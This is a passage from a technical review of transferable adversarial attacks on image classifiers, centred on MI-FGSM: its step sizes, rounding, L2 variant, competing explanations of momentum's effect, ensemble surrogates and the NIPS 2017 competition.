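| ARES | 4/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 20/255 | 5 | 4 |

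*attack.py* uses the setting that Kurakin and colleagues used for I-FGSM at ε = 16. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so a pixel value can always reach the limit with a few steps to spare. In ARES, the 20 steps are just enough for a pixel value to reach one limit, cross to the other and return. Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 for handwritten digits. On a colour photograph, that would be 76.5 grey levels, almost five times the usual limit.

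The description "MI-FGSM with ten iterations" does not fully specify the attack, because the step size α can vary. Torchattacks takes α as a separate setting and does not adjust it when the user changes ε. If the user raises ε to 16/255 but leaves α at 2/255, the perturbation can reach the limit in eight steps. At ε = 32/255, it can never reach the limit, because ten steps change each pixel by at most 20/255. To reproduce the original settings, the user has to set α to 1.6/255.

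MindSpore's code has a similar problem. Its documentation defines both ε and α as proportions of the data range, but the momentum attack multiplies only ε by the width of that range before clipping, and adds α unscaled. This makes no difference when pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is the default. If they ran from 0 to 255, an ε of 0.3 would set the limit at 76.5, but five steps of 0.1 could change a value by only half a grey level, and the attack would look far weaker than it is.

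The libraries also differ on the valid range. Torchattacks and ARES always clip to the range from 0 to 1, and MindSpore clips to bounds the user sets. *attack.py* combines the ε limit and the valid range before the loop starts by computing the lowest and highest permitted value of every pixel, so it needs only one clip per step. In CleverHans, the minimum and maximum pixel values are optional and have no default, so only the ε limit applies if the user omits them.

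### Rounding to whole grey levels

The loop produces fractional pixel values, but an 8-bit image file stores only whole numbers. An attacker who submits the image as a file therefore has to round, as *attack.py* does when it saves a PNG. With ε = 16 and *T* = 10, changes of 3.2, 6.4, 9.6 and 12.8 become 3, 6, 10 and 13. The eleven possible changes remain distinct, and none shifts by more than 0.4. At ε = 4, the smallest limit in the 2017 contest, each step is 0.4. Changes of 1.6 and 2.4 both become 2, and their negatives both become −2, so only nine distinct changes remain.

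Rounding to the nearest whole number cannot break the limit if the original values and ε are whole numbers, because the ends of the permitted interval are then whole numbers too. If ε is 76.5, a change that reaches the limit can round to 77. Dropping the fraction, as many type conversions do, can break the limit even when ε is a whole number. With ε = 16, an original value of 100 that should fall to 84 may be computed as 83.99999, which then becomes 83, a change of 17. A final clip on the whole-number image removes the problem. Saving the image in a lossy format such as JPEG can also push pixel values past the limit afterwards.

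The default steps in Torchattacks, ARES and *attack.py* are whole grey levels, so apart from small arithmetic errors their outputs need no rounding. Outputs from the original settings do need rounding. An experiment that passes unrounded numbers to the victim tests a slightly different image from the one a real attacker could send. The difference is probably small at ε = 16, but becomes larger relative to the perturbation as ε shrinks.

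### The L2 version

For attackers who limit the L2 norm instead, Dong and colleagues define the momentum iterative fast gradient method (MI-FGM). It accumulates gradients in exactly the same way but drops the sign function:

$$x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \, \frac{g_{t+1}}{\|g_{t+1}\|_2}, \qquad \alpha = \varepsilon / T$$

Each step has an L2 norm of exactly α, so the triangle inequality again bounds the L2 norm of the total perturbation by α*T* = ε. The total reaches this limit only if all the steps point the same way. Ten steps at right angles to one another would give a total with norm ε/√10, about a third of the limit. Since each step keeps the relative sizes of the entries in *g*, a pixel value is no longer restricted to eleven possible changes.

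Dong and colleagues set the L2 limit to 16√*N* for an image with *N* pixel values, which is the L2 norm of a perturbation that changes every value by the full ε = 16. Every perturbation within the L∞ limit therefore also satisfies the L2 limit, but the L2 limit allows much larger changes to individual values. In a 299-by-299 colour photograph, it would allow an attacker to change about 1,050 of the 268,203 pixel values from 0 to 255 and leave the others alone.

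With Inception v3 as the surrogate, 67.6% of the images from MI-FGM fooled Inception v4, a later network in the same family, compared with 39.9% for the same attack without momentum and 41.0% for a single L2 step. Momentum thus helped under the L2 limit too. MI-FGSM's rate on the same pair was 48.8% with an L∞ limit of 16, but MI-FGM's higher rate doesn't show that its step is better, because its limit allowed a much larger set of changes.

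In the L2 version of ARES, the step size is again free. If the total change has an L2 norm above ε, the code scales it down to norm ε and then clips the image to the valid range. Clipping cannot break the L2 limit, because it only moves pixel values closer to the original. Unlike with the L∞ box, however, the result is not always the nearest permitted image. Suppose two black pixel values, both 0, have changed by −3 and 4, and the L2 limit is 2.5. The change has norm 5, so the code halves it to −1.5 and 2 and then clips it to 0 and 2. The nearest permitted change is 0 and 2.5.

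### Attacks that look for a small change

MI-FGSM takes ε as an input and tries to do as much damage as possible within it. Another family of attacks treats the size of the change as something to minimise. Dong and colleagues write their objective as

$$\min_{x^*} \; \lambda \, \|x^* - x\|_p - J(x^*, y)$$

where λ is the price of distance relative to loss. The attacker chooses λ and finds out afterwards how large the change is. The two problems are closely related. Suppose that an image minimises this objective exactly and lies at distance *d* from the original. No other image within *d* can have a higher loss, since it would then score better on the objective, so the image also solves the constrained problem with ε = *d*. But the attacker cannot specify *d* in advance, and Dong and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that it will fall below a required value. They left these attacks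 out of their experiments for that reason.

The Carlini and Wagner attack is the best-known example of an attack without a fixed perturbation limit. CleverHans's L2 version has no setting for ε. It uses a constant to weigh misclassification against distance and finds a good value for that constant by binary search, with five rounds of up to 1,000 iterations by default. If a round succeeds, the next can put more weight on distance, and if it fails, the next can put less. According to the documentation, the method achieves smaller changes than other attacks but is often much slower.

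A preset limit suits a contest better. In the 2017 competition, the organisers supplied 5,000 images and set a limit between 4 and 16. Each attack had to produce one adversarial image for each original, and the organisers ran all of these images through every submitted defence. Because every attack had the same limit, they could be ranked by the share of errors alone. If entrants had chosen their own distances, the ranking would also have had to weigh success rate against the size of the change.

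The limit also suits attacks on models that the attacker cannot inspect. The smallest change that fools the surrogate moves the image only just across the surrogate's decision boundary, which separates images that it labels differently. The victim's boundary is usually somewhere else. An attacker who can't observe the victim's outputs doesn't know when to stop, and so has good reason to change the image as much as the limit allows. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a "confidence" setting for a similar purpose. Raising it makes the surrogate misclassify the image by a wider margin, but requires a larger L2 change.

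MI-FGSM does not find the smallest change that fools the victim model. Even if a change of 3 would be enough, the attack at ε = 16 will still change many pixel values by much more. A success at ε = 16 therefore does not show whether the attack would have succeeded at ε = 4. The attack may also miss an adversarial example that exists within the limit, so a failure does not prove that there is none.

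An attacker can run a gradient attack repeatedly to search for the smallest change that fools the model. In *ifgm.py* (Sharma and Carlini, 2017), Sharma modified the CleverHans version of the iterative gradient attack to allow a search over ε. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* documents a simpler attack that moves the image along its gradient by increasing amounts until the model misclassifies it. An attacker can also run MI-FGSM at several limits and keep the smallest one that succeeds, but this gives only an upper bound on the smallest successful change. When α = ε/*T*, changing ε also changes the step size and the path, so an attack that succeeds at ε = 6 could fail at ε = 7, and a binary search could miss the smallest successful ε.

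### Raising the limit from 1 to 40

Dong and colleagues raised ε from 1 to 40 to test how it affects the success rate. They made the adversarial images on Inception v3 and tested them on that network and on ResNet-152, which the attack had not used. On Inception v3, the success curves of I-FGSM and MI-FGSM coincided and soon reached 100%. The success rate of FGSM fell when the perturbation was large, which they attribute to the linear approximation failing over long distances.

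On ResNet-152, the success rates of all three attacks rose roughly in proportion to ε, and MI-FGSM's rose fastest. An attacker can therefore reach a given success rate on this network with a smaller, less visible perturbation by using MI-FGSM than by using either of the other two.

However, the number of iterations *T* grew with ε, because Dong and colleagues fixed the step size α at 1. At ε = 1, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM take a single step and are identical to FGSM. At ε = 40, they take 40 steps. The two can still be compared fairly at each ε, because they take the same number of steps, but the slope of each curve reflects both the larger perturbation and the extra iterations. At a fixed ε of 16, Dong and colleagues found that extra iterations lowered I-FGSM's black-box success rate, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Some of the growing gap between the two curves may therefore come from the extra iterations.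 Fixing *T* at 10 and varying α from 0.1 to 4 would have isolated the effect of ε.

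## What momentum does to transfer, and why

In the experiment that introduced MI-FGSM, adding momentum to I-FGSM roughly doubled the share of adversarial images that fooled a network the attack had not used. Momentum also helped in later tests, although MI-FGSM's lead over the one-step FGSM looks much smaller in recent data. Several explanations for the gain fit the results, but researchers have tested few of them directly.

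### The original experiment

Dong and colleagues used four normally trained networks as surrogates, one at a time: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16, *T* = 10 and μ = 1. When Inception v3 was the surrogate, Inception v4 misclassified 28.2% of the images from FGSM, 22.8% of those from I-FGSM and 48.8% of those from MI-FGSM. Inception v3 itself misclassified every image from both iterative attacks.

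The table gives each attack's success rate on its own surrogate, followed by its average success rate on the other three networks (calculated from the published rates).

| Surrogate | FGSM: surrogate / others | I-FGSM: surrogate / others | MI-FGSM: surrogate / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.3% / 26.6% | 100.0% / 19.6% | 100.0% / 44.1% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% / 28.8% | 99.9% / 26.6% | 99.9% / 55.6% |
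| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3% / 28.8% | 99.6% / 27.1% | 99.5% / 60.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.9% / 30.2% | 98.6% / 23.5% | 98.5% / 49.1% |

MI-FGSM transferred best in all twelve pairings of surrogate and victim, with success rates between 1.8 and 3 times those of I-FGSM. Chance is not a plausible cause, because most of the gaps exceed 25 percentage points, and the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 1.6 points with 1,000 images.

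The harm from iterating without momentum was less consistent. I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM in ten of the twelve pairings but better in the other two, both with Inception v3 as the victim.

### Varying the decay factor and the number of iterations

Dong and colleagues then kept Inception v3 as the surrogate and raised μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The success rate against each of the other three networks rose until μ was about 1 and then fell.

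MI-FGSM at μ = 1 thus lies between I-FGSM (μ = 0) and FGSM (the limit of very large μ), and it transfers much better than either. Several of the explanations below, taken alone, imply that FGSM should transfer best, so this comparison is a useful check on them.

A separate test varied *T* from 1 to 10. As *T* rose, I-FGSM's success rate on the other networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. The two attacks had the same success rates on Inception v3, so they differed only in transfer. Both are identical to FGSM at *T* = 1, so MI-FGSM's rate on Inception v4 must have risen from 28.2% before levelling off.

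Since α = ε/*T*, raising *T* adds more gradient computations and also shrinks each step. The test cannot show which of these makes I-FGSM transfer worse.

### A newer benchmark

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with the same ε, step size and number of iterations. Its 1,000 images come from an ImageNet-compatible set and are resized from 299 to 224 pixels a side. The benchmark has thirteen test columns, one of which is the surrogate itself. The table shows the convolutional networks separately, then the overall averages.

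| Tested on | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% |
| Published average, all 13 columns | 30.3% | 27.7% | 38.3% |
| Average without the surrogate (arithmetic) | 28.7% | 21.7% | 33.1% |

The published averages overstate how well the iterative attacks transfer, because they include success on the surrogate, where an iterative attack almost always works. Without the surrogate column, MI-FGSM leads I-FGSM by about 11 points and FGSM by only 4 or 5. The remaining columns include transformers and defences, and the choice of attack makes very little difference on some of them, which also narrows the gaps between the averages.

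Even on the three other convolutional networks, MI-FGSM's average is only about 4 points above FGSM's, compared with about 24 points in the original experiment. The most similar tests in the two studies both attack Inception v3 from a ResNet surrogate. With ResNet-152, Dong and colleagues measured 35.0% for FGSM, 26.7% for I-FGSM and 53.6% for MI-FGSM. With ResNet-50, the corresponding rates in the benchmark are 32.8%, 17.7% and 37.4%. Momentum roughly doubled I-FGSM's rate in both cases, but its lead over FGSM was almost 19 points in the original experiment and less than 5 in the benchmark.

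The cause of this difference is unclear because the surrogates, images and image sizes all differ. The doubling over I-FGSM looks fairly robust, but the large lead over FGSM may not be.

### Beyond ten iterations

The original test of MI-FGSM stopped at ten iterations. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *The Power of Decaying Steps* that its transfer eventually deteriorates as iterations increase, as I-FGSM's does. When they attacked Inception v3 with examples crafted on ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255, I-FGSM's success rate peaked at 37.1% with two iterations and fell to 15.5% with twenty.

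The figure for two iterations is almost the same as the 37.4% that MI-FGSM reached with ten iterations in the benchmark, on the same pair of architectures. The two papers' experiments differed, so the match may be partly accidental. Still, momentum's apparent advantage may come partly from comparing the attacks at a number of iterations poorly suited to I-FGSM.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) partly answers this worry by comparing PGD and the momentum attack, each at its best step. Both attacks ran for 100 steps of size 2/255, with ε at 16/255. The best step was chosen by leave-one-out validation, in which the choice for each case depends only on the other cases. The momentum attack had the higher success rate in all 26 surrogate-victim pairs that can be compared from the results, by 2.9 to 20.1 points. With ResNet-34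 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the victim, for example, the success rate was 24.2% for PGD and 37.1% for the momentum attack.

Momentum therefore does more than protect against running too many iterations. However, the comparison doesn't cover stopping early on a path of 2/255 steps, because I-FGSM with *T* = 2 takes two steps of 8/255.

There are two competing explanations for MI-FGSM's decline at high iteration counts. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, attributes it to over-accumulation of gradients, and found the same decline in several other momentum attacks. This is plausible when gradients are simply summed, because the fiftieth gradient then has only a fiftieth of the total weight. Tao and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the decline to steps that do not shrink as the attack proceeds, and report that shrinking them improves both stability and transfer.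 This result supports their explanation but does not rule out over-accumulation as a second cause.

Extra iterations do not necessarily reduce transfer, either. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) drops the rule α = ε/*T* and recommends more iterations with clipping and larger steps, which are intended to reduce overfitting. It argues that the benefit of more iterations can exceed the loss from clipping. If so, small steps may have caused some of the drop in transfer that seemed to come from extra iterations in the original sweep of *T*.

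### Steadier steps

Dong and colleagues begin their explanation with the direction of the steps. They found that successive perturbations on Inception v3 had a higher cosine similarity with MI-FGSM than with I-FGSM, averaged over the 1,000 images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For two sign steps with no zero entries, it equals the share of pixel values that move in the same direction both times minus the share that reverse.

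This confirms that momentum steadies the steps, which is expected because successive accumulated gradients share most of their terms. If every normalised gradient were independent, normally distributed noise, successive I-FGSM steps would have a cosine similarity of about 0. With μ = 1, the first two MI-FGSM steps would have a similarity of about 0.5, and the last two of ten about 0.8, even though the gradients contained no information about how to fool a network.

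*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports that, after momentum accumulation, the similarity between gradients from different rounds rises quickly over the first few rounds and then stabilises. The paper presents this as evidence that momentum brings the gradients into common directions, and suggests that the early steps may be weaker because this has not yet happened. Accumulating random gradients would also produce a rising curve, so the shape of the curve alone is weak evidence.

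Neither measurement tests whether a steadier direction improves transfer. The sweep of μ is a closer test, and its result is mixed. Raising μ above 1 gives the early gradients more weight and should make the direction even steadier, but transfer falls. Some steadiness seems to help, provided the attack can still respond to new gradients.

### A larger change under the same limit

Dong and colleagues also offer a less flattering interpretation. Steps that agree add up, so the final perturbation has a larger L2 norm, and that alone might help it to fool other models. The relation is exact if no step has a zero entry and clipping never intervenes:

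$$\|x^*_T - x\|_2 = \varepsilon \sqrt{N} \, \sqrt{\frac{1 + (T-1)\,\bar{c}}{T}}$$

Here *N* is the number of pixel values and $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of steps, not only successive ones. With ten steps, an average similarity of 0.1 gives a perturbation with 44% of the largest possible L2 norm, and an average of 0.5 gives 74%.

Larger perturbations could explain part of MI-FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM in transfer, but they cannot explain why MI-FGSM also transferred better than FGSM in all twelve pairings of the original experiment. FGSM's single step changes every pixel value by the full ε, except where the gradient is zero or the value is too close to black or white, so almost no perturbation within the same L∞ limit has a larger L2 norm.

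The attacks under an L2 limit partly control for perturbation size. Dong and colleagues gave the one-step, iterative and momentum versions the same L2 limit, and momentum again did best in all twelve pairings, outperforming the one-step attack by at least 14.8 points. But the perturbations may still differ in size, because the one-step attack uses the whole limit before any clipping to valid pixel values, while the iterative attack may fall well short of it if its steps point in different directions. Without the final norms, we can't tell how much of the gap between the two iterative versions comes from size.

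Wang and colleagues (2020) held the L2 norm fixed in a different experiment by stopping every attack when its perturbation reached a chosen norm. Perturbations of equal size still differed in how well they transferred, but these attacks differed in how they penalised the size of the change, not in whether they used momentum. A direct test would compare I-FGSM and MI-FGSM perturbations with the same final L2 norm. Size remains a credible partial explanation until someone does this.

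### Maxima peculiar to one model

Dong and colleagues prefer the explanation that momentum helps the attack avoid poor local maxima. Adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar decision boundaries around an image. But a network may also have small exceptional regions, or "holes", where it misclassifies images that other networks get right. I-FGSM follows the current gradient into such a region and stays there, whereas the accumulated gradient may carry MI-FGSM across it.

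*BlackboxBench* gives some support to the idea that transfer depends on weaknesses that two models share. It compared twelve networks from four families, using them as both surrogates and victims. Transfer was higher between networks for which attacks produced similar distributions of perturbations. Sharing a family or basic mechanism predicted transfer less reliably. However, the published comparisons used other attacks, and they don't show that momentum favours the shared weaknesses.

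The claim that momentum helps the attack escape poor local maxima is harder to test. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both fool the surrogate almost every time, so success on the surrogate does not distinguish good maxima from poor ones. The loss may not distinguish them either, because Mądry and colleagues found very similar losses at widely separated maxima. If the only sign of a poor maximum is that the image fails to transfer, saying that I-FGSM ends in poor maxima just restates that its images transfer less well.

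Flatness could serve as an independent measure. A maximum is flat if the loss remains high when the image changes slightly. Tao and colleagues (2026) cite recent work suggesting that examples at flat maxima transfer better. In the 2026 benchmark, reverse adversarial perturbation, an attack that searches for flat regions, averaged 53.6% against MI-FGSM's 38.3%, though it needs extra gradient computations. This is evidence that flatness matters, but supporting the explanation of momentum would also require showing that MI-FGSM ends in flatter regions than I-FGSM.

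Dong and colleagues also compare attacking a model to training one. Optimisers with momentum often produce models that generalise better, so by this analogy momentum should also help attacks transfer. I-FGSM transfers best at two iterations and worse with more, which resembles a model that overfits as training continues and would benefit from early stopping.

The analogy explains little, because it doesn't identify what momentum changes about the image. It is more useful for making predictions. Dong and colleagues suggested that other techniques for improving generalisation should also improve transfer, and later attacks have borrowed such techniques with some success. However, that success is compatible with several different mechanisms.

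### Interactions between perturbed pixels

The most developed theory looks at how the parts of a perturbation depend on one another. Wang and colleagues (2020) treat each changed pixel value, or each small region, as a player in a cooperative game. Let *v*(*S*) be the effect on the surrogate when the attacker applies only the changes in the set *S*. They measure this effect by how far the highest score of a wrong class exceeds the score of the correct one. The interaction between units *i* and *j* is an average, over sets *S* of other units, of

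$$v(S \cup \{i, j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

Suppose applying *i* alone raises the effect by 1, applying *j* alone raises it by 2, and applying both raises it by 5. With nothing else present, their interaction is 5 − (1 + 2) = 2. The hypothesis is that large interactions reflect an intricate pattern fitted to the surrogate, which another network is unlikely to respond to in the same way.

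*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to twelve attacks, including MI-FGSM. It uses the increase in the loss as the effect and approximates the loss by a quadratic function, so the interaction between two units is $\delta_i H_{ij} \delta_j$, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss is linear in the pixel values, every interaction is zero. The theory is therefore about how far an attack exploits the curvature of the surrogate's loss.

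A small example shows why momentum might reduce this. The loss is linear in one direction and curves upwards in another, with a second derivative of 1. The gradient starts at 1 in both. The example compares one step of size 3 with three steps of size 1, all without the sign function. Here the momentum attack uses the rule in the two papers' proofs, which follows the mean of all the gradients so far.

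| Attack | Change in linear direction | Change in curved direction | Total interaction | Total interaction divided by squared L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Three steps, current gradient | 3 | 7 | 49 | 0.84 |
| Three steps, mean gradient | 3 | 4.67 | 21.8 | 0.71 |

In the curved direction the gradient grows as the image moves, so an attack that follows the current gradient moves further with each step. The mean gradient lags behind the current one, which reduces the imbalance. (The total here includes a term for each unit paired with itself, as in the papers' quadratic formula.) For many tiny steps whose sizes add up to β, Zhang and colleagues derive that a component of the initial gradient along a direction with curvature λ is multiplied by $(e^{\beta\lambda} - 1)/\lambda$, compared with β where the curvature is zero.

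The proof that momentum lowers interactions applies to a simplified attack, without the sign function, clipping or gradient normalisation. It also assumes that the perturbation does not significantly change which units in the network are active. Replacing the sum with a mean is harmless in itself, since the two have the same signs. But without the sign function, a growing gradient lengthens the step, which cannot happen in MI-FGSM. The proof also gives the two attacks the same total step size, but not perturbations of the same L2 norm, and interactions grow with the square of the perturbation's size. In the example, the order of the two attacks stays the same after correcting for size, but the proof does not establish that it always will.

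The experimental evidence for the link between interactions and transfer is better than the evidence for the role of momentum. Both papers found that attack settings with smaller average interactions transferred better, in tests with two ResNets and two DenseNets and perturbations of equal L2 norm. The later paper reports a small sample of 50 images.

Wang and colleagues (2020) also tested the effect of interactions directly by adding a penalty on them to the PGD attack. With DenseNet-201 as the source model and Inception v4 as the target, the penalty raised the success rate from 37.6% to 63.0%, and across their tests a heavier penalty gave more transfer. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that penalising interactions can increase transfer, but it doesn't show that momentum increases transfer in the same way.

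Zhang and colleagues propose a reason for the link. Suppose the surrogate is given a photograph of a cat and ranks "dog" as the next most likely label. An attack that exploits this network closely may push the image towards "dog". If the victim ranks "horse" second, much of that push does little to fool it. A perturbation that mainly weakens "cat", without favouring one alternative, should work on both networks. This explanation assumes that networks usually differ in their second-ranked labels, and it applies less clearly when they agree.

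Low interaction alone cannot explain transfer. The one-step attack has the smallest interactions in the example above, and both papers prove that, under their assumptions, multi-step attacks have larger interactions than one-step attacks. If transfer depended only on low interaction, we would expect FGSM to transfer better than MI-FGSM. It didn't, probably because it is too weak even against its own surrogate. Momentum seems to preserve much of the strength of repeated gradient steps while limiting how closely the perturbation fits one network, which is the compromise Dong and colleagues originally described.

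The relation may also depend on the order of the interactions, which is the number of other units present as context. Zhang and colleagues find that high-order interactions transfer less well than low-order ones. But *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) found that, among adversarial images with high average interactions, transfer increased with the order. The two findings do not contradict each other outright, because that study measured interactions between the pixels of whole images, while Zhang and colleagues measured them between parts of the perturbation.

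## Attacking several surrogate models at once

Even with momentum, MI-FGSM on a single surrogate takes all its gradients from one network. An attacker who has several networks can compute each gradient from all of them. A perturbation that fools three networks is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of any one of them, so it is more likely to fool a fourth, much as a model trained on more data is more likely to generalize.

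Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced attacks on several surrogate models at once in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, mainly for targeted attacks. Targeted examples made with existing methods almost never produced the chosen label on another network, but many of those made on several networks did. The ensemble examples also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier that Liu and colleagues could not inspect. Their method averaged the networks' predicted probabilities. Dong and colleagues compared this with averaging the losses and with their own proposal, averaging the logits.

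### Three ways to average

The softmax function turns a network's logits, its raw class scores, into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

For *K* models with weights $w_k$ that are not negative and sum to 1, the attacker can average the logits, the probabilities or the cross-entropy losses:

$$J_{\text{logits}} = -\log \, \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k l_k\Big)_y$$

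$$J_{\text{predictions}} = -\log \sum_k w_k \, p_{k,y} \qquad\quad J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_{k,y}$$

MI-FGSM then uses the gradient of the combined loss, and the rest of the loop stays the same. Extra models don't loosen the perturbation limit, but they add computation. Ten iterations on three networks take thirty gradient computations instead of ten.

### A worked example with two models

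Suppose two equally weighted models classify images into two classes. Model A gives the correct class a logit of 3 and the wrong class a logit of 0, so its probability for the correct class is 0.953. Model B gives them logits of 0 and 1, so its probability for the correct class is 0.269 and it already misclassifies the image.

With two classes, only the margin matters, which is the correct class's logit minus the wrong one's. The margin is 3 for model A and −1 for model B. The image has two pixel values. Raising either one by one unit raises B's margin by 1, but it lowers A's margin by 2 for the first pixel and by 8 for the second.

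The goal of any attack on the combined loss is to lower both models' margins, but the three formulas weight the models differently. Combining logits gives model *k* a weight of $w_k(1 - \bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the probability computed from the average margin. The weight is $w_k \, p_k(1 - p_k) / \sum_j w_j p_j$ when combining predictions and $w_k(1 - p_k)$ when combining losses.

| Average of | Weight on A | Weight on B | Gradient of the combined loss | Sign step |
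|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.134 | 0.134 | (0.134, 0.941) | (1, 1) |
| Predictions | 0.037 | 0.161 | (−0.087, 0.135) | (−1, 1) |
| Losses | 0.024 | 0.366 | (−0.318, −0.176) | (−1, −1) |

All three sign steps differ. When the attacker averages losses, B has about fifteen times the weight of A, although B already misclassifies the input. The step lowers both pixel values, which pushes B further into error and makes A more confident in the correct label. Averaging predictions reduces the imbalance to about four to one. If B gave the correct class a probability close to zero, B would have almost no weight under this method. Averaging logits weights the two models equally, because they share a single error term.

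Dong and colleagues justify averaging logits by arguing that logits capture the logarithmic relationships between probabilities, so the average combines more detailed outputs. They did not test this explanation, and the equal weighting may matter as much. Logit averaging also has a weakness, because networks may produce logits on different scales. Doubling all of a network's logits leaves its chosen label unchanged but doubles its influence on the average.

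### Holding one network out

To compare the three formulas, Dong and colleagues took the four normally trained networks from their single-surrogate tests, attacked three of them together and used the fourth as the victim. They kept ε at 16, used ten iterations and weighted the models equally. The table shows success rates on the victim.

| Victim | FGSM, logits | I-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, predictions | MI-FGSM, loss |
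|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Logits gave the best transfer for every victim, and did so for FGSM and I-FGSM as well. With MI-FGSM, their lead over predictions was 2.6 to 4.6 points. Momentum made a much larger difference, adding 16 to 26 points to I-FGSM's rate. (Dong and colleagues also describe logits as consistently best on the surrogates themselves. Their results contain two small exceptions, both with ResNet-152 as the victim.)

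With one surrogate, I-FGSM usually transferred worse than FGSM, but with three it transferred better to every victim. This fits the overfitting explanation, because repeated steps do less harm to transfer when the image has to fit several networks. It also means that momentum and extra surrogates partly have the same effect. With one surrogate, MI-FGSM's success rates were about twice I-FGSM's, but with three they were only 1.2 to 1.6 times as high.

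ResNet-152 was the hardest model to fool, probably because two of the three surrogates used against it were Inception models and the third, Inception-ResNet v2, is partly based on the Inception design. The number of surrogates is therefore only a rough guide to how much an ensemble will help.

Whether averaging predictions or averaging losses works better may depend on whether the attack is targeted. In the 2017 competition, the FatFingers team found that averaging losses worked better than averaging probabilities for targeted attacks. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is never smaller than the loss of the averaged probabilities (0.68 versus 0.49 in the example above). A targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen label, so reducing the average loss also lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged probabilities. An untargeted attack tries to raise the loss, and raising an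 upper bound doesn't guarantee that the smaller loss will rise. FatFingers also argued that averaging losses keeps the parameters of different networks separate, which makes the optimisation easier.

### Adversarially trained victims

Dong and colleagues then added three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network partly on adversarial examples made on other networks. Two were versions of Inception v3 and one was a version of Inception-ResNet v2. MI-FGSM had fooled the Inception-ResNet v2 version at most 15.7% of the time when it used a single normally trained surrogate.

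This time they held out one adversarially trained network at a time and attacked the other six by averaging their logits, running 20 iterations. MI-FGSM's success rates on the three held-out networks were 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3%, about twice those of I-FGSM (18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9%). The lowest rate was again on Inception-ResNet v2.

Dong and colleagues concluded that even these networks, the most robust on ImageNet that they knew of, were vulnerable to black-box attacks. But each set of surrogates included the other two adversarially trained networks, which helped the attacker considerably. For each Inception v3 victim, one of those two was another Inception v3 trained in nearly the same way. The test therefore doesn't show how well an attacker with only normally trained networks would do.

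Targeted attacks remained difficult to transfer. With six surrogates and ε raised to 48, MI-FGSM caused a normally trained victim to predict the chosen label for 11.4% to 17.6% of images, compared with 3.3% to 9.0% for I-FGSM. The rate stayed below 1% on adversarially trained victims, although it was always above 99% on the surrogates.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised the competition, which had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. According to the organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the final round in October 2017 had 91 entries for untargeted attacks, 65 for targeted attacks and 107 for defences. Entrants submitted programs, which the organisers ran on 5,000 secret images. These were new photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, and they had ImageNet labels. Entrants had a separate set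 of 1,000 images for development.

The organisers divided the images into batches of 100 and drew ε for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. An attack had 500 seconds per batch and scored nothing for images it failed to finish. The organisers clipped every output to the limit, so attacks whose steps could overshoot ε, such as the winning targeted entry, did not break the rules. Untargeted programs received no labels, so the runner-up, Sangxia Huang, used one classifier's predicted labels.

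An untargeted attack earned a point whenever a defence misclassified one of its images, and a targeted attack earned one only for the chosen label. The score was the share of possible points:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|\,N} \sum_{d \in D} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[\, d(a(I_k)) \ne y_k \,\big]$$

Here *D* is the set of defences that processed all the images, *N* is 5,000, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The published totals imply 525,000 possible points, or 105 defences.

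Dong and his teammates entered as TSAIL. Their two winning attacks averaged logits, with μ = 1 and the following weights.

| Surrogate | Untargeted | Targeted, ε below 8 | Targeted, ε of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1/7.25 | 1/3 | 4/11 |
| Inception v4 | 1/7.25 | – | – |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 1/7.25 | – | – |
| ResNet | 1/7.25 | – | – |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 0.25/7.25 | – | 1/11 |
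| Inception v3, ensemble adversarially trained (3 models) | 1/7.25 | – | 1/11 |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarially trained (4 models) | 1/7.25 | – | 1/11 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 1/7.25 | 2/3 | 4/11 |
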